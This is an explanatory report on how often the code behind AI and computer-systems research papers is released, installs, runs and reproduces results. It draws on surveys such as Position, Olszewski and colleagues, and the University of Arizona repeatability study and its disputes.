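# Does the code behind AI research papers run? What studies found and why it often fails

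## What it means for research code to run

Research code is the software that scientists write to carry out the experiments they report. Nearly every experimental paper in artificial intelligence depends on such code, and many authors put theirs online, usually in a repository (a shared folder, most often on the website GitHub), so that other people can check the work or build on it. People who download this code often cannot get it to run. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, tried the code of 298 machine-learning papers from computer-security conferences and could not run 56% of it. Other teams report quite different rates, but they tested different papers and meant different things by "run".

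### Where a published number comes from

An AI paper typically proposes a method, trains a model with it and reports a score, such as 84.2% of questions answered correctly on a standard test. A program produces that score by loading the data, adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers inside the model that training sets) over thousands of small steps, giving the finished model the test questions and counting the correct answers. The paper describes these steps in a few pages, but the program specifies every detail, including how fast the parameters change and when training stops.

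Authors leave out a lot of that detail. Olszewski and colleagues read 744 papers and found that 267 did not describe the hyperparameters, the settings that authors choose before training. Papers with Code's *Tips for Publishing Research Code* (2020), a guide from a website that collected papers and their repositories, recommends publishing the evaluation code because experiments often depend on subtle details that a paper cannot always explain.

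The same guide lists five things that a good release contains. The first is the dependencies, the outside software the program needs, which Python programmers usually list in a file named requirements.txt. The next three are the training code, the evaluation code, and a checkpoint, a file of the trained model's learned parameters that lets others test the model without training it again. The last is a README, a page of instructions with a table of results and the exact commands that produce them. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has encouraged its authors to include the same five things. The data is also part of the release, and some studies call the whole bundle an "artifact".

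### What an outsider does

Attempts to run a release follow much the same steps. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) set up 51 releases on blank cloud machines, including AdaLoRA, a 2023 method for adapting a language model to a new task. To run AdaLoRA, an outsider first copies the repository, which takes one command. It takes longer to build the environment, which consists of the operating system, the drivers, the version of the programming language and the dependencies.

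AI code runs on layers of software that must be compatible with one another. The top layer consists of Python libraries such as PyTorch, which supplies the building blocks of neural networks. PyTorch relies on CUDA, the software that lets programs use Nvidia's graphics chips (GPUs), and CUDA relies on the chip's driver. A copy of PyTorch built for the wrong version of CUDA can install without error and then crash at the first calculation.

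Dependencies are easiest to install if the authors pinned them, meaning they recorded the exact version of each. If they listed only "PyTorch", the installer fetches the current version, which may differ a lot from theirs. The outsider then downloads the data and the checkpoint, often from another server because they are too big for the repository, and puts them in the folders the code reads from.

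The outsider then runs the command in the README. NeurIPS (2022) says authors' instructions should contain the exact command and environment. AdaLoRA's repository, for example, has a script named run_glue.py that applies the method to GLUE, a standard set of language tests. When the program finishes, the outsider compares its output with the numbers in the paper's table.

### From available to reimplemented

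An attempt can stop at several points along the way, and studies that report a "success rate" differ in which point they counted. It helps to give each stage a name:

1. Available: an outsider can download the code itself.
2. Installs: the environment builds and every dependency loads.
3. Runs: the main documented command finishes and produces output, whether or not the output is right. The main documented command is the one that the authors' instructions give for producing the paper's main result.
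4. Reproduces: running the authors' code gives the published result within a stated margin.
5. Survives reimplementation: someone writes new code from the paper's description, and the claim still holds.

A link to a repository doesn't always make a paper's code available, because the repository may contain no code. Olszewski and colleagues found papers whose linked repositories were still empty years after publication. *Position* (2026), which surveyed the large vision and machine-learning conferences, notes that a repository can collect thousands of stars (GitHub's bookmarks) while containing only an introduction to the paper.

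Installing code is also easy to confuse with running it. *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a series of checks on 44 recent AI repositories. The first check scans the code, without executing it, for imports (the lines that load other software) that the environment cannot satisfy. Next, the model's training or inference script has to run on an ordinary processor at the smallest workable setting. Then PyTorch, or whatever framework the code uses, has to detect the GPU, carry out a calculation on it and finally work across several GPUs. An environment can pass the scan and fail every later check, because the scan cannot detect clashes between installed packages.

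*SetupX* (2026) sets a stricter standard for installation. It counts an environment as correct only if the repository's own tests and documented commands run in it with no failure caused by the set-up. A crash from a bug in the repository's code would not count against the environment, so a release can install correctly by this standard and still not run.

Some well-known figures measure only whether code installs. The University of Arizona's *Repeatability in Computer Science* took 601 papers, mostly on computer systems, looked for their code and tried to build it (turn the source text into a program that can be run). It called success at this "weak repeatability". Code that builds may still crash on its first input, so a build rate will tend to make a field look better than a rate for running would.

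Whether a result counts as reproduced depends on how far it may differ from the published figure, and testers choose that margin. Olszewski and colleagues accepted results within 5% of the published figure in 2023, and within 10% in a later study. Some margin is reasonable because training involves chance, so two runs of the same program rarely produce exactly the same model.

The first four stages must be passed in order. Reimplementation doesn't depend on them, because a person can write new code for a paper published without any. A claim can therefore fail at the first stage and pass at the last. Other claims pass the first four stages and fail reimplementation, because a bug that inflates a score inflates it for everyone who runs the same code.

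### "Reproducible" and "replicable"

Researchers have no agreed terms for these stages. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 papers on reproducibility published since 2017 and found that they covered eight separate topics, including how to choose between two models and what incentives researchers have to be careful. Only about 17% of the papers dealt mainly with whether a different team can get the same results from the original code and data, and another 16% with whether it can get them from different code or data. Across the papers, "repeatability", "reproducibility" and "replicability" were used interchangeably.

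Official definitions have helped less than they might. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), computing's main professional society, awards badges to papers whose code reviewers have tested, and in 2020 it swapped the meanings of two of them. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), "reproduced" means that an independent group obtained the result with the author's own artifacts, and "replicated" means that the group developed its own. Before that May the meanings were reversed, as the older definitions in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) show. A "replicated" badge from 2019 therefore means the same as a "reproduced" badge from 2021.

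*A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) compared definitions of reproducibility from six contexts and judged them incompatible. Newer papers add their own terms. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026), for example, calls rerunning the code "computational" reproducibility and an independent implementation "experimental" reproducibility.

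This report uses "reproduces" only for results obtained with the authors' own code, which matches ACM's current usage and that of Raff and colleagues. Testing a claim with newly written code is called "reimplementation". The report avoids "replicate" because the word has been used with conflicting meanings.

### Hard cases

Many repositories include a demo, a short script that shows the trained model handling an input or two. If the demo works but the training script crashes, the release does not run, because the demo does not produce the paper's result. If the release also includes a checkpoint and a command that repeats the paper's evaluation on it, that command can count as the main documented one, and the release runs if it finishes. When a paper's whole contribution is a better way to train, though, a finished evaluation is weak evidence that the contribution works, so a careful tester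 will record training and evaluation separately.

Some programs finish without producing any results. Olszewski and colleagues describe a paper that claimed a performance gain, but whose code printed "DONE!" and created no files. By the definition above, this code does not run, because it produces nothing to compare with the paper. Olszewski and colleagues were more lenient and counted code that executed as running, even if it lacked arguments or outputs.

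Whether a program that finishes only on a tiny sample of the data counts as running depends on who made the sample tiny. A tester may shrink an experiment on purpose to save time. The *DeployBench* check on AdaLoRA uses 64 training examples and three training steps, and it requires a new file that only the method's central component writes, so importing the library or running a toy example is not enough to pass. Passing is good evidence that the code runs, but not that it reproduces the published score. A small test can also miss a failure, such as a full-length job that runs out of memory after nine hours. If the release works only on a small sample that the authors bundled with it, because they withheld the rest of the data or because the full job crashes, the documented command does not finish and the release does not run.

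Code that needs a one-line fix is probably the most common difficulty in deciding whether code runs. For example, a program may stop at once because it points to a folder on the author's laptop, then work after an outsider changes that line. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, sensibly counted code that ran unedited separately from code that ran after small edits. A rate that combines the two should come with a warning, because the difficulty of a repair depends on who makes it. An experienced engineer can fix in a minute what takes a student a week. *ReproBridge* (2026) examines how much of a successful reproduction comes from the release and how much from the skill of whoever fills its gaps.

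Finally, some code runs only on its authors' own cluster, a large group of linked computers. Such code counts as not running if it fails for an outsider with comparable machines, for example because its scripts call a job scheduler that exists only in the authors' laboratory. If the outsider has no comparable machines, the result should be recorded as "not tested". Similarly, NeurIPS asks that code ideally be "self-contained and executable" but accepts that special hardware or paid software may prevent this.

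### One set of papers, three percentages

Even when the stages are defined, a success rate means little unless its denominator is clear. Suppose testers take 200 papers, 120 of which have published code. Of those 120 releases, 90 install, 60 run and 25 reproduce the published result.

| Stage | Number | Share of papers | Share of releases | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers examined | 200 | 100% | – | – |
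| Code available | 120 | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Installs | 90 | 45% | 75% | 75% |
| Runs | 60 | 30% | 50% | 67% |
| Reproduces | 25 | 12.5% | 21% | 42% |

Someone could truthfully report that 30%, 50% or 67% of the code runs, depending on where they start counting. A reader who picks one of the papers at random has a 30% chance of ending up with working code. The chance rises to 50% for someone who has already found a repository, and to 67% for someone who has also installed the code. The last figure is highest because it leaves out everyone who failed at an earlier step.

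The share of papers whose code runs equals the share of releases that run multiplied by the fraction of papers that have a release, here 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Real studies show a similar gap between the two shares. In their 2025 study, Olszewski and colleagues got 35% of the releases to run, but only 29% of the 2,009 papers had a release, so the code ran for 10% of the papers.

The two shares can even move in opposite directions. Suppose that pressure from a conference leads to code releases for 40 more of the 200 papers, but only 10 of those releases run. Now 70 papers have running code, so the share of papers rises from 30% to 35%, while the share of releases falls from 50% to 44% (70 of 160). Someone who saw only the second figure would think things had got worse, although there is more working code than before.

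Excluding releases also changes the result. If 60 of 120 releases run and 15 of the failures need a robot that the testers don't own, dropping those 15 raises the share that run from 50% to 57% (60 of 105). The University of Arizona team excluded papers that needed special hardware. The 2025 security study kept them in the total as a separate category, which made up 11% of the releases. Without them, its 35% would be about 39%.

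How a study selects its code can matter more than any of this. All 51 releases in *DeployBench* run, because Wang and colleagues excluded the candidates they could not get working themselves. That filter makes sense for testing AI agents, models that install software and run commands on their own, which is why they built the collection. If an agent had a 50% success rate, it would have failed on half of these working releases, but that rate would not measure how much research code is broken.

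## How many AI conference papers come with code

A little under half of papers at the biggest AI conferences come with code, according to *Position*, a 2026 paper by Samet Hicsonmez, Nermin Samet and Renaud Marlet. They surveyed NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which cover machine learning in general, and CVPR and ICCV, which cover computer vision. Other counts range from about 20% to 74%, mostly because the people counting looked for code in different places or relied on what authors reported. The share of papers that release code is an upper limit on the share whose code runs, since nobody can run unreleased code.

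### A search of 55,377 papers

Hicsonmez and colleagues downloaded the papers that the five conferences accepted from 2021 to 2025, along with their supplementary pages, and extracted every web address. A language model used the text around each address to pick the one most likely to lead to the paper's own code. The team then tried to download that repository. If the address led to a project page instead, a script looked there for a link to the repository. The language model then checked the downloaded files for training code, test code and the trained model's weights (its checkpoint).

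The model was small, with 8 billion parameters. The team adjusted its instructions until its answers matched a person's on 100 sampled papers, so the match doesn't give an independent error rate. The team thinks the remaining errors are small and tend to overstate how much code exists.

Dividing the papers that have training or test code by the papers downloaded gives these shares:

| Conference | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
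|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 39% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 44% |
| ICCV (every other year) | 42% | – | 48% | – | 41% |
| ICLR | 48% | 52% | 52% | 53% | 53% |
| ICML | 31% | 40% | 43% | 44% | 44% |
| NeurIPS | 38% | 38% | 46% | 51% | 49% |

The share of papers with code rose at all five conferences after 2021 and then stopped rising. In 2025 it fell by seven points at ICCV and by about two at CVPR and NeurIPS, and stayed level at ICLR and ICML. *Position* describes a marked decline at every conference that year, which its own counts don't quite support. Only training code became rarer at all five between their last two editions, falling from 46% to 35% of papers at ICCV and from 49% to 47% at ICLR.

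The 2025 figure for NeurIPS, 49%, may be too high. The team counted 1,927 repositories with training code, 2,079 with test code and 2,608 with at least one of them. If those numbers are right, 1,210 repositories had one kind of code without the other, a strange jump from 318 the year before. If the two kinds had overlapped as much as in 2024, the NeurIPS figure would be about 41%.

Part of the drop may also be because some authors had not yet released their code. The team collected its citation counts in January 2026. If it copied the repositories around then, authors at ICCV (October 2025) and NeurIPS (December 2025) had very little time to tidy up and publish their code. Some will have done so since, though Hicsonmez and colleagues say it is easy to find repositories still marked "code coming soon" after a year or more.

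The conferences have also grown much larger, so the number of papers with code has risen even where the share has not. The five conferences had 3,006 papers with code in 2021 and 8,432 in 2025.

### Dead links and empty repositories

Many papers contain apparent code links that lead to nothing usable. In 2025 the language model found apparent code links in 14,885 of 17,908 papers (83%), but the team could copy a repository for only 10,478 of those papers.

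*Position* attributes most of these failures to addresses that no longer work, and the rest to cases where the model picked a link to someone else's tool. Another cause at NeurIPS is probably the checklist that authors have to append to their papers. Its standard wording includes links to the conference's code policy, which the model may well have taken for code. The checklist in *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in machine learning, shows these links. The number of NeurIPS papers without any web address fell from 684 in 2023 to 2 in 2024, and the share of supposed code links that the team could not copy rose from 25% in 2024 to 41% in 2025.

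At the other four conferences, 24% of the links failed in 2025. *Automatic Analysis of Available Source Code of Top Artificial Intelligence Conference Papers* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found only 8.1% of repositories inaccessible for papers from 2010 to 2019, and its team corrected their program's mistakes by hand. So a good part of the 24% may be model errors rather than code that has disappeared.

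About a fifth of the repositories that the team copied for 2025 had neither training nor test code, and some contained only a short README. The increase in such repositories explains most of the decline at the vision conferences. At ICCV, the share of papers linking to a repository that the team could copy barely changed between 2023 and 2025 (56% to 54%), but the share of those repositories without code rose from 14% to 24%. The pattern at CVPR was similar but weaker.

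### Why one study found 20% and another 50%

*Paper2Code* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system that writes code from a paper's text, reported that only 19.5% of the papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2024 came with code. The counts in *Position* give 49% for the same conferences and year.

The two teams searched different parts of the paper. Seo and colleagues collected the abstracts, mainly from arXiv, the site where researchers post papers before or alongside publication, and checked whether each one contained a GitHub address. Their method misses a link in a footnote or an appendix, a link to a project page, and code hosted anywhere but GitHub. Searching the full text turned up about two and a half times as many papers with code at each conference:

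| 2024 conference | GitHub link in the abstract | Code found through the full text |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 21% | 53% |
| ICML | 17% | 44% |
| NeurIPS | 21% | 51% |

The abstract search can also overcount papers with code, because the team did not check that the repositories contained anything. The 19.5% is best read as the share of papers that mention a GitHub repository in the abstract. The full-text figure is a better guide to whether code exists.

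Lin and colleagues did search full texts, and they too found code for only 20.5% of 36,679 papers at ten AI conferences. Their figure is that low because it averages 2010 to 2019, when the share rose from about 5% to about 35%. The website Papers with Code listed only about half of the papers for which they found code. The site disappeared in mid-2025, and some of its links between papers and code are permanently lost, according to López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*.

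Code is released less often in some related fields. Olszewski and colleagues found released code for 29% of the security papers they studied. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) looked at 3,967 biomedical articles that built or tested statistical or machine-learning prediction models, and 12.2% of them shared their code.

### What conferences have asked for

The highest figure, 74.4%, comes from NeurIPS 2019. That year the conference introduced a code policy, a checklist on which authors state what their paper includes, and a challenge inviting outsiders to reproduce accepted papers. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, compared the result with two earlier conferences:

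| Conference | Papers submitted | With code at submission | With code at final version | Policy on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | 4,856 | not given | under 50% | Authors may attach it |
| ICML 2019 | 3,424 | 36% | 67% | "Highly" encouraged, and a factor in decisions |
| NeurIPS 2019 | 6,743 | 40% | 74.4% | Expected, but not required, for accepted papers with experiments on a new algorithm |

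Pineau and colleagues concluded that a voluntary policy was enough for the time being, and they answered the objections they had heard. They suggested that authors who cannot release their data for privacy reasons add results on a public dataset. Companies worried about proprietary software, yet most papers by industry authors had code by the final deadline, even though few had it at submission. Some experiments need more computing power than a reviewer has, but other groups had rebuilt even AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, within months. The last objection was that shared code spreads its authors' mistakes. Pineau and colleagues agreed that writing new code from a paper's description has value, but argued that having the original code makes it much easier to check a result.

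The 74.4% is far higher than the other counts. Lin and colleagues found code for somewhat over 40% of papers from the same conference and year, and the survey in *Position* reports 38% for NeurIPS two years later. The main reason is probably that the 74.4% appears to rest on authors' own answers. Pineau and colleagues found that, at submission, a reviewer had confirmed the code for only 71.5% of the papers whose authors said they had included it. If the same share held for the final versions, about 53% of papers would have had code. However, reviewers may have overlooked some files, and a search for links cannot find code that authors submitted as a zip file.

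Language-processing conferences have the same problem with self-reporting. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed the checklists of 10,405 submissions from 2020 and 2021. Authors said they linked to code in 45.9% of them. Magnusson and colleagues estimated that the true rate might be 32.8% if authors overstated it as much as they did at NeurIPS. They noted that some authors may have answered "yes" because they planned to release the code later.

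Conferences have not become stricter about code since 2019, and NeurIPS has softened its wording. In 2020 it described code as "expected but not enforced" for papers with experiments on a new algorithm or dataset. NeurIPS (2026) encourages authors to submit code for review and "strongly" encourages them to publish it with accepted papers. Authors must complete the checklist, but they may answer "no" to the question about code, and a paper cannot be rejected for lacking code unless the code is central to its contribution, as with a new benchmark.

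ICML's 2026 instructions encourage authors to submit code and promise, in almost the same words as in 2019, to take its availability into account, but reviewers are free to ignore the code. In 2019 only reviewers and conference officials could see submitted code, according to *FAQ on ICML 2019 Code Submission Policy*. In 2026 ICML publishes the supplementary files of accepted papers on OpenReview, the website that handles its reviewing, so a paper can have public code that a search of its final PDF would miss. Authors who want to cite code in the final version must archive it themselves.

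ICLR recommends ending a paper with a paragraph on what the authors did to make the work reproducible, which could, for example, refer to a link to anonymous source code. Both the paragraph and the code are optional. IJCAI, another general AI conference, accepts papers without code if reviewers are convinced that someone could reproduce the result from the description. VLDB, a leading database conference, does require authors to submit code.

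When releasing code is optional, authors need a reason to do the work, and the evidence that it benefits them is mixed. *Position* found that papers with public code had more than twice as many citations on average, though better papers may be more likely to come with code. Magnusson and colleagues found almost no difference in acceptance rates between submissions that linked to code and those that did not.

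### Partial releases

Most disagreements about borderline cases come down to how much of a release has to be there before it counts. Adding up the 2025 counts for all five conferences in *Position* shows how far each choice moves the share:

| A paper counts as having code if it has... | Papers | Share of 17,908 |
|---|---|---|
| a link that looks like code | 14,885 | 83% |
| a repository that the team could copy | 10,478 | 59% |
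| training or test code | 8,432 | 47% |
| test code | 7,588 | 42% |
| training code | 7,029 | 39% |
| trained weights | 3,682 | 21% |

A repository that contains only a promise to add code later should not count as a release. *Position* proposes that a reviewer check, by the time the conference opens, that each repository contains the expected software. This would take little work, and a program could do most of it.

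Test code without training code still counts as a release, but a limited one. If the model's weights are also available, an outsider can check the reported score, but cannot tell what data the model was trained on or how many attempts the authors made before picking the best one. Companies often release code this way to protect their methods, which can be a reasonable compromise.

At most 44% of the 2025 papers with code also provide a trained model. For the rest, an outsider has to repeat the training before seeing any score. That takes little compute for a small classifier, but most people can't do it for a large model.

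The survey did not record whether the data was available, and code may not run without its data. In language research, Magnusson and colleagues found that 28.9% of submissions that collected new data offered no way to download it.

Even the 39% figure overstates how many papers come with complete training code. The language model's instructions let it answer "yes" if it found any training-related code, or just explicit training instructions. A repository that covers one of a paper's six experiments therefore counts the same as one that covers all six. Papers often leave out code for extra steps that raise their scores, such as averaging several models' predictions.

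Some papers have no experiments and so no code to release, which lowers the share of papers with code. About 9% of NeurIPS submissions in 2019 gave theory as their main subject. If the same fraction of the 2025 papers neither needed nor had code, the share among the remaining papers would be about 52% instead of 47%. Theoretical papers have become a smaller part of these conferences, so they do not explain why the share has recently stagnated.

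## How much effort and author help a test includes

Once testers have found a paper's code, their success rate depends partly on how long they spend on it and whether they ask the authors for help. Christian Collberg, Todd Proebsting and a group of students at the University of Arizona tried to build the code behind several hundred papers on computer systems. They reported success rates of 32%, 48% and 54% for the same papers, depending on how much time and help they allowed.

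*Repeatability in Computer Systems Research* (2016) grew out of a failed request for code. In 2012, Collberg and Proebsting read a security paper, thought they saw a way to defeat its method, and asked the authors for the program to demonstrate this. When nobody answered, they tried to write the program themselves, but the paper used a variable without defining it and defined a function without using it. They asked about these gaps and got one reply, from an author who remembered little of the work. They then requested the source code under the state's public-records law. The university's lawyers could not find it on any of the university's systems and asked for $2,263.66 to search the authors' emails, which Collberg and Proebsting declined to pay.

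### Thirty minutes per program

For *Measuring Reproducibility in Computer Systems Research* (2013), Collberg, Proebsting and colleagues started with 613 papers from eight conferences and five journals on subjects such as operating systems, databases, programming languages and security. They excluded 74 theoretical papers and 24 that needed hardware they did not have. Of the remaining 515, 85 included a link to code. A web search found code for another 65.

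For the remaining papers, they emailed the authors. Collberg wrote that he had been looking at the paper, would like to try the program, and could not find it online. He did not mention a study. They sent a reminder a few weeks later to anyone who had not replied. To avoid writing to anyone about more than one paper, the team dropped 105 papers that shared an author with another. The 260 requests they sent brought in 81 more programs. The team now had code for 231 of 410 papers (the 515 minus the 105 dropped).

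Students tried to build each program, usually on the newest version of Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. They had 30 minutes, not counting downloads and installation, and could add missing libraries and correct file paths. Collberg and Proebsting told them to mark doubtful cases as buildable. The students got 123 programs to build, and 102 of those also ran without errors. The team published 102 out of 410, or 24.9%, as the reproducibility rate.

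### The dispute

Researchers soon looked up why their programs had failed, and many blamed the testers. John Regehr, whose paper presented a tool for shrinking the test cases that expose compiler bugs, wrote in a blog post that the student testers had given up because they could not install four pieces of software. Two of the four, flex and GNU indent, are ordinary Linux tools. A reader of the post looked at the log for OpenStream, a programming-language extension, and noted that a web search for the error message would have led to the missing package.

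In *Reproducing (un)reproducibility results*, Peter Bailis built several of the "unreproducible" systems in roughly ten minutes each. He had a stake in the result because the students had also failed to build one of his programs. In *reproducibility in cs*, Gaudet read the logs and found that a student had used the wrong compiler, that text file encoding had caused several failures, and that a missing piece of hardware had been recorded as a build failure. Gaudet liked the idea of the study but thought that having an undergraduate try for half an hour was a poor check, and warned that shaming researchers would not persuade more of them to publish code.

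Computer scientists at Brown University organised a public re-check, *Examining "Reproducibility in Computer Science"*, in which anyone could dispute a verdict and anyone without a conflict of interest could test the program again. They borrowed their standard, a "person having ordinary skill in the art", from patent law. Reviewers could make small, reasonable changes, but they had to fail a program that needed ingenuity, even if their fix worked.

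The volunteers re-examined 36 of the programs that the Arizona team had marked as not building, and 34 of them built. They also found three papers that did not belong in the study. The 94% error rate can't be applied to all the failures, because volunteers tended to pick programs that somebody had reason to think worked, and about half of the 34 had already drawn a formal dispute. Nobody re-examined another 77 programs, including 14 disputed ones. The Brown organisers also warned that some authors might have fixed their code after reading the Arizona logs, and that programs may build on one platform and fail on another. If all 34 corrections are right, the share of the 410 papers whose code built rises from 30% to 38%.

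Some of the errors had made the field look better than it was. One group told Brown that their paper had no public code, and that when the Arizona team wrote to them, they had sent a tool from a different paper. The organisers still thanked Collberg's team for starting the discussion and for publishing all their data, without which nobody could have found the mistakes. Others were less kind. Collberg said he had become "the most hated man in computer science" to the friend who wrote *Reproducibility in Computer Science* (2016), a blog post defending the study.

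### Three rates for the same papers

The version Collberg and Proebsting published in 2016 covered 601 papers from the same conferences and journals. They excluded papers without code behind the results, papers that needed special hardware, and papers whose authors they had already emailed, which left 402. They were strict about what counted as available. They recorded "code not available" if the authors sent only part of the code or a compiled program without its source, promised to send it soon and never did, wanted a signed licence or non-disclosure agreement, asked for credit in any follow-up work, or took longer than two months.

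This time one assistant had 30 minutes to build each program, and if that failed, another had unlimited time. The team then surveyed the authors, 59.5% of whom responded, and asked them to check how their paper had been classified and whether a program that had failed should build. Each program fell into one of four categories: it built within 30 minutes, it built in more than 30 minutes, it failed but its author said it built with reasonable effort, or it failed and its author either did not reply or conceded there might be problems.

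| What counts as success | Papers, out of 402 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The code builds within 30 minutes | 130 | 32.3% |
| It builds, with no time limit | 194 | 48.3% |
| It builds, or its author says that it does | 217 | 54.0% |

The 32.3% rate is meant to represent the situation of a conference reviewer, who has little time and cannot talk to the authors. The 48.3% rate is for someone with plenty of time but no access to the main developer. Collberg and Proebsting found that main developers were often unavailable because students had graduated, email addresses no longer worked, or, in one case, the developer had died. The 54.0% rate approximates the situation of a reader who gets help from the authors on request. It would have been somewhat higher if more authors had completed the survey.

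All three rates measure whether code builds, not whether it runs. The 2013 study also tested whether programs ran, and 21 of the 123 that built did not. If the same proportion failed to run in the later study, its 48.3% would fall to about 40%. People easily confuse the two measures. Even the friendly blog post reported that about half of the papers had code that passed the basic tests of "compiling and running".

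The survey also led to corrections, again in both directions. According to the University of Arizona's paper-by-paper results, the team had listed one program as refused until they found an overlooked email from its author, and they then built it. They had counted another program as built within 30 minutes, but its authors explained that the students had compiled only part of it and that the rest was not available, so the team moved it to the "refused" column. They kept out a paper on database indexes that surveyed existing techniques, although its author said there was code behind it. One author called the validation process "frankly, absurd".

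The University of Arizona team answered further complaints in a list of frequently asked questions. It counted code under a non-disclosure agreement as unavailable because conferences such as OSDI, on operating systems, refuse submissions that come with one. If authors had released their code since the study, the team would add a link to the results table but leave the classification unchanged, because the study was closed and it would correct only clerical errors. Closing the study was reasonable, because otherwise the rate would have come to measure how authors react when someone publishes their names in a list of failures. The rule on non-disclosure agreements is harder to defend as a description of whether readers can get the code, since many of them could sign one.

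### What each concession adds

Lifting the time limit raised the rate by 16 points, and accepting the authors' word raised it by another 6. The gains are larger as a share of the programs the team had. In 2013 the team obtained code for 56% of the papers they counted. If that figure was about the same in the final study, the three rates correspond to roughly 57%, 86% and 96% of the programs they obtained. Almost all the remaining failures would then be papers without code, which more testing could not have changed.

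Emailing authors made more difference than the extra time. Without the emails, the 2013 team would have had code for 150 of 515 papers, or 29%. With them, it had code for 56%, but that figure is too high. To avoid emailing anyone twice, the team had dropped 105 papers, all of them papers whose code it had not found online. If their authors had sent code as often as the others did, the share would have been about 51%, so emailing raised it by about 22 points.

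Extra time does not fully explain the jump from 32% to 48%, because a different person made the second attempt. Some of the 64 additional programs may have needed three hours of work, and others ten minutes from somebody who recognised the error message. OpenStream suggests that the testers often failed for lack of skill. The final results still list it as a program that the team could not build even without a time limit, but one of the Brown volunteers built it.

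### Four kinds of author help

"With the authors' help" can mean that the authors sent the code, answered questions about it, repaired it, or only stated that it works. An outsider can learn very different things from each.

Sending the code makes a test possible but does not make it easier. The main danger is that the code may differ from what was used for the paper. One author told the Arizona team that the files were "at least 99% close" to the final version. Collberg and Proebsting asked in their survey whether the published code was identical to what the authors had run for the paper. Of 177 respondents, 83.1% said yes, 12.4% said no but could provide the right version, and 4.5% said no and could not provide it.

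When authors answer questions, they fill gaps in the instructions and can make it possible to repeat work that nobody could otherwise repeat. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), for instance, describes an attempt to repeat an experiment in which people judged a tool for detecting translation errors, and it thanks Jannis Vamvas and Rico Sennrich for their assistance. A success of this kind shows that the release is sufficient with its authors' help, but a later reader who has only the release may still fail.

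Repairing the code changes what is being tested. Collberg and Proebsting argued that a cleaned-up version released long after publication helps people build on the work but can't be used to check the published results. A tester who accepts repairs should therefore keep the original files and report the outcomes for both versions.

An author's statement that the code works is the weakest of the four, because nobody outside the group has built anything. It still has some value. When the Brown volunteers re-checked disputed failures, all but one of the programs built, leaving aside papers that did not belong in the study. The programs that built included two that the Arizona team had credited only on the author's word, OpenStream and a defence against network spoofing called LOT. Authors probably know whether their code builds, but they are less likely to know whether it builds on a machine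 they did not set up.

| Test | Authors send the code | Authors answer questions | Authors repair the code | Authors say that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, 32.3% and 48.3% | Yes, within two months and without conditions | No | No | Does not count |
| Arizona, 54.0% | Yes, on the same terms | No | No | Counts as success |
| Brown re-check | Not part of the check | Only by filing a dispute | Not intended, but possible | Can prompt a new test |

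The 54.0% is meant to represent what a reader could build with help from responsive authors, but nobody in the study sent an author an error message, received advice and tried again. The study instead used the author's prediction of whether that exchange would have worked. Some authors had offered more help. A reader of Regehr's post said their group had guessed what the email was for and replied with detailed build instructions, but heard nothing back.

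### How often authors answer

Authors' help matters only if they give it. Researchers in several fields have kept count of their requests:

| Who asked, and for what | Requests | Got a reply | Got what they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collberg and colleagues: code for computer-systems papers | 260 | 88% | 31% |
| Reviewers of clinical-trial methods: code that the paper offered on request | 22 | 68% | 64% |
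| Editors of an astrophysics code library: a place to download the code | 46 | 41% | 9% |
| A project on language-processing research: details of human evaluations | 116 | 39% | 13% |

The clinical-trial figures come from *A review of available software for adaptive clinical trial design* (2019), whose authors wrote only to people who had said in print that their code was available on request, and told them what the request was for. This is the easiest case, yet more than a third of the requests produced no code. The astrophysics figures, from *Schroedinger's code* (2018), cover programs that the library's editors had failed to find by other means, so the low yield is less surprising.

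In an earlier round in 2012, the editors received replies from 33% of authors and code from 13%. *Practices in source code sharing in astrophysics* (2013) appears to describe the same round, and says that 87% of authors refused to share. That is unfair to some of them, because only about 20% replied that the code was not available. The other two-thirds did not reply, and some may never have seen the request because of an abandoned address or a full inbox.

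The last row of the table concerns experiments with human judges, not code. Ehud Reiter's *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws* describes ReproHum, a project to repeat experiments in which people judge the output of language-processing systems. None of the 116 papers the team picked contained enough detail to repeat the experiment, so the team wrote to the authors. They heard back about 45 papers and got enough information for 15. Reiter suspects that many researchers see papers mainly as CV entries. He also thinks it plausible that the authors who helped care more about their research than the others. If he is right, a study that tests only papers with helpful authors will overstate how well the rest would do.

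Collberg's team got far more replies than ReproHum, perhaps because "where is your code?" is a quick question to answer. Most replies were refusals, though friendly and often apologetic. One author had lost everything when three disks crashed at once. Another had relied on a student who had since left and was the only person able to operate the system. Several had built their programs on commercial software or worked for companies that would not release the code. A professor wrote that the group had stopped sharing its simulator because it had spent more time getting outsiders up to speed than on its own research.

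### What budget is fair

Short time limits are popular because they reduce the work. Spending half an hour on each of the 231 programs from 2013 would take about three working weeks, while spending a day on each would take roughly a working year. But a failure after 30 minutes mostly shows that a program cannot be set up quickly. A third of the programs that the Arizona team eventually built had failed the 30-minute attempt.

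Thirty minutes is also much less than a serious user would spend. Researchers who commented on Regehr's post said they would happily spend a day on a system they needed, since comparing it with their own would take many days anyway. One of them had needed about a day to build a two-year-old version of Firefox, despite building current versions regularly. But the 32% figure is more realistic for someone who wants to try five methods and keep the best, because they will drop any that don't work within the hour.

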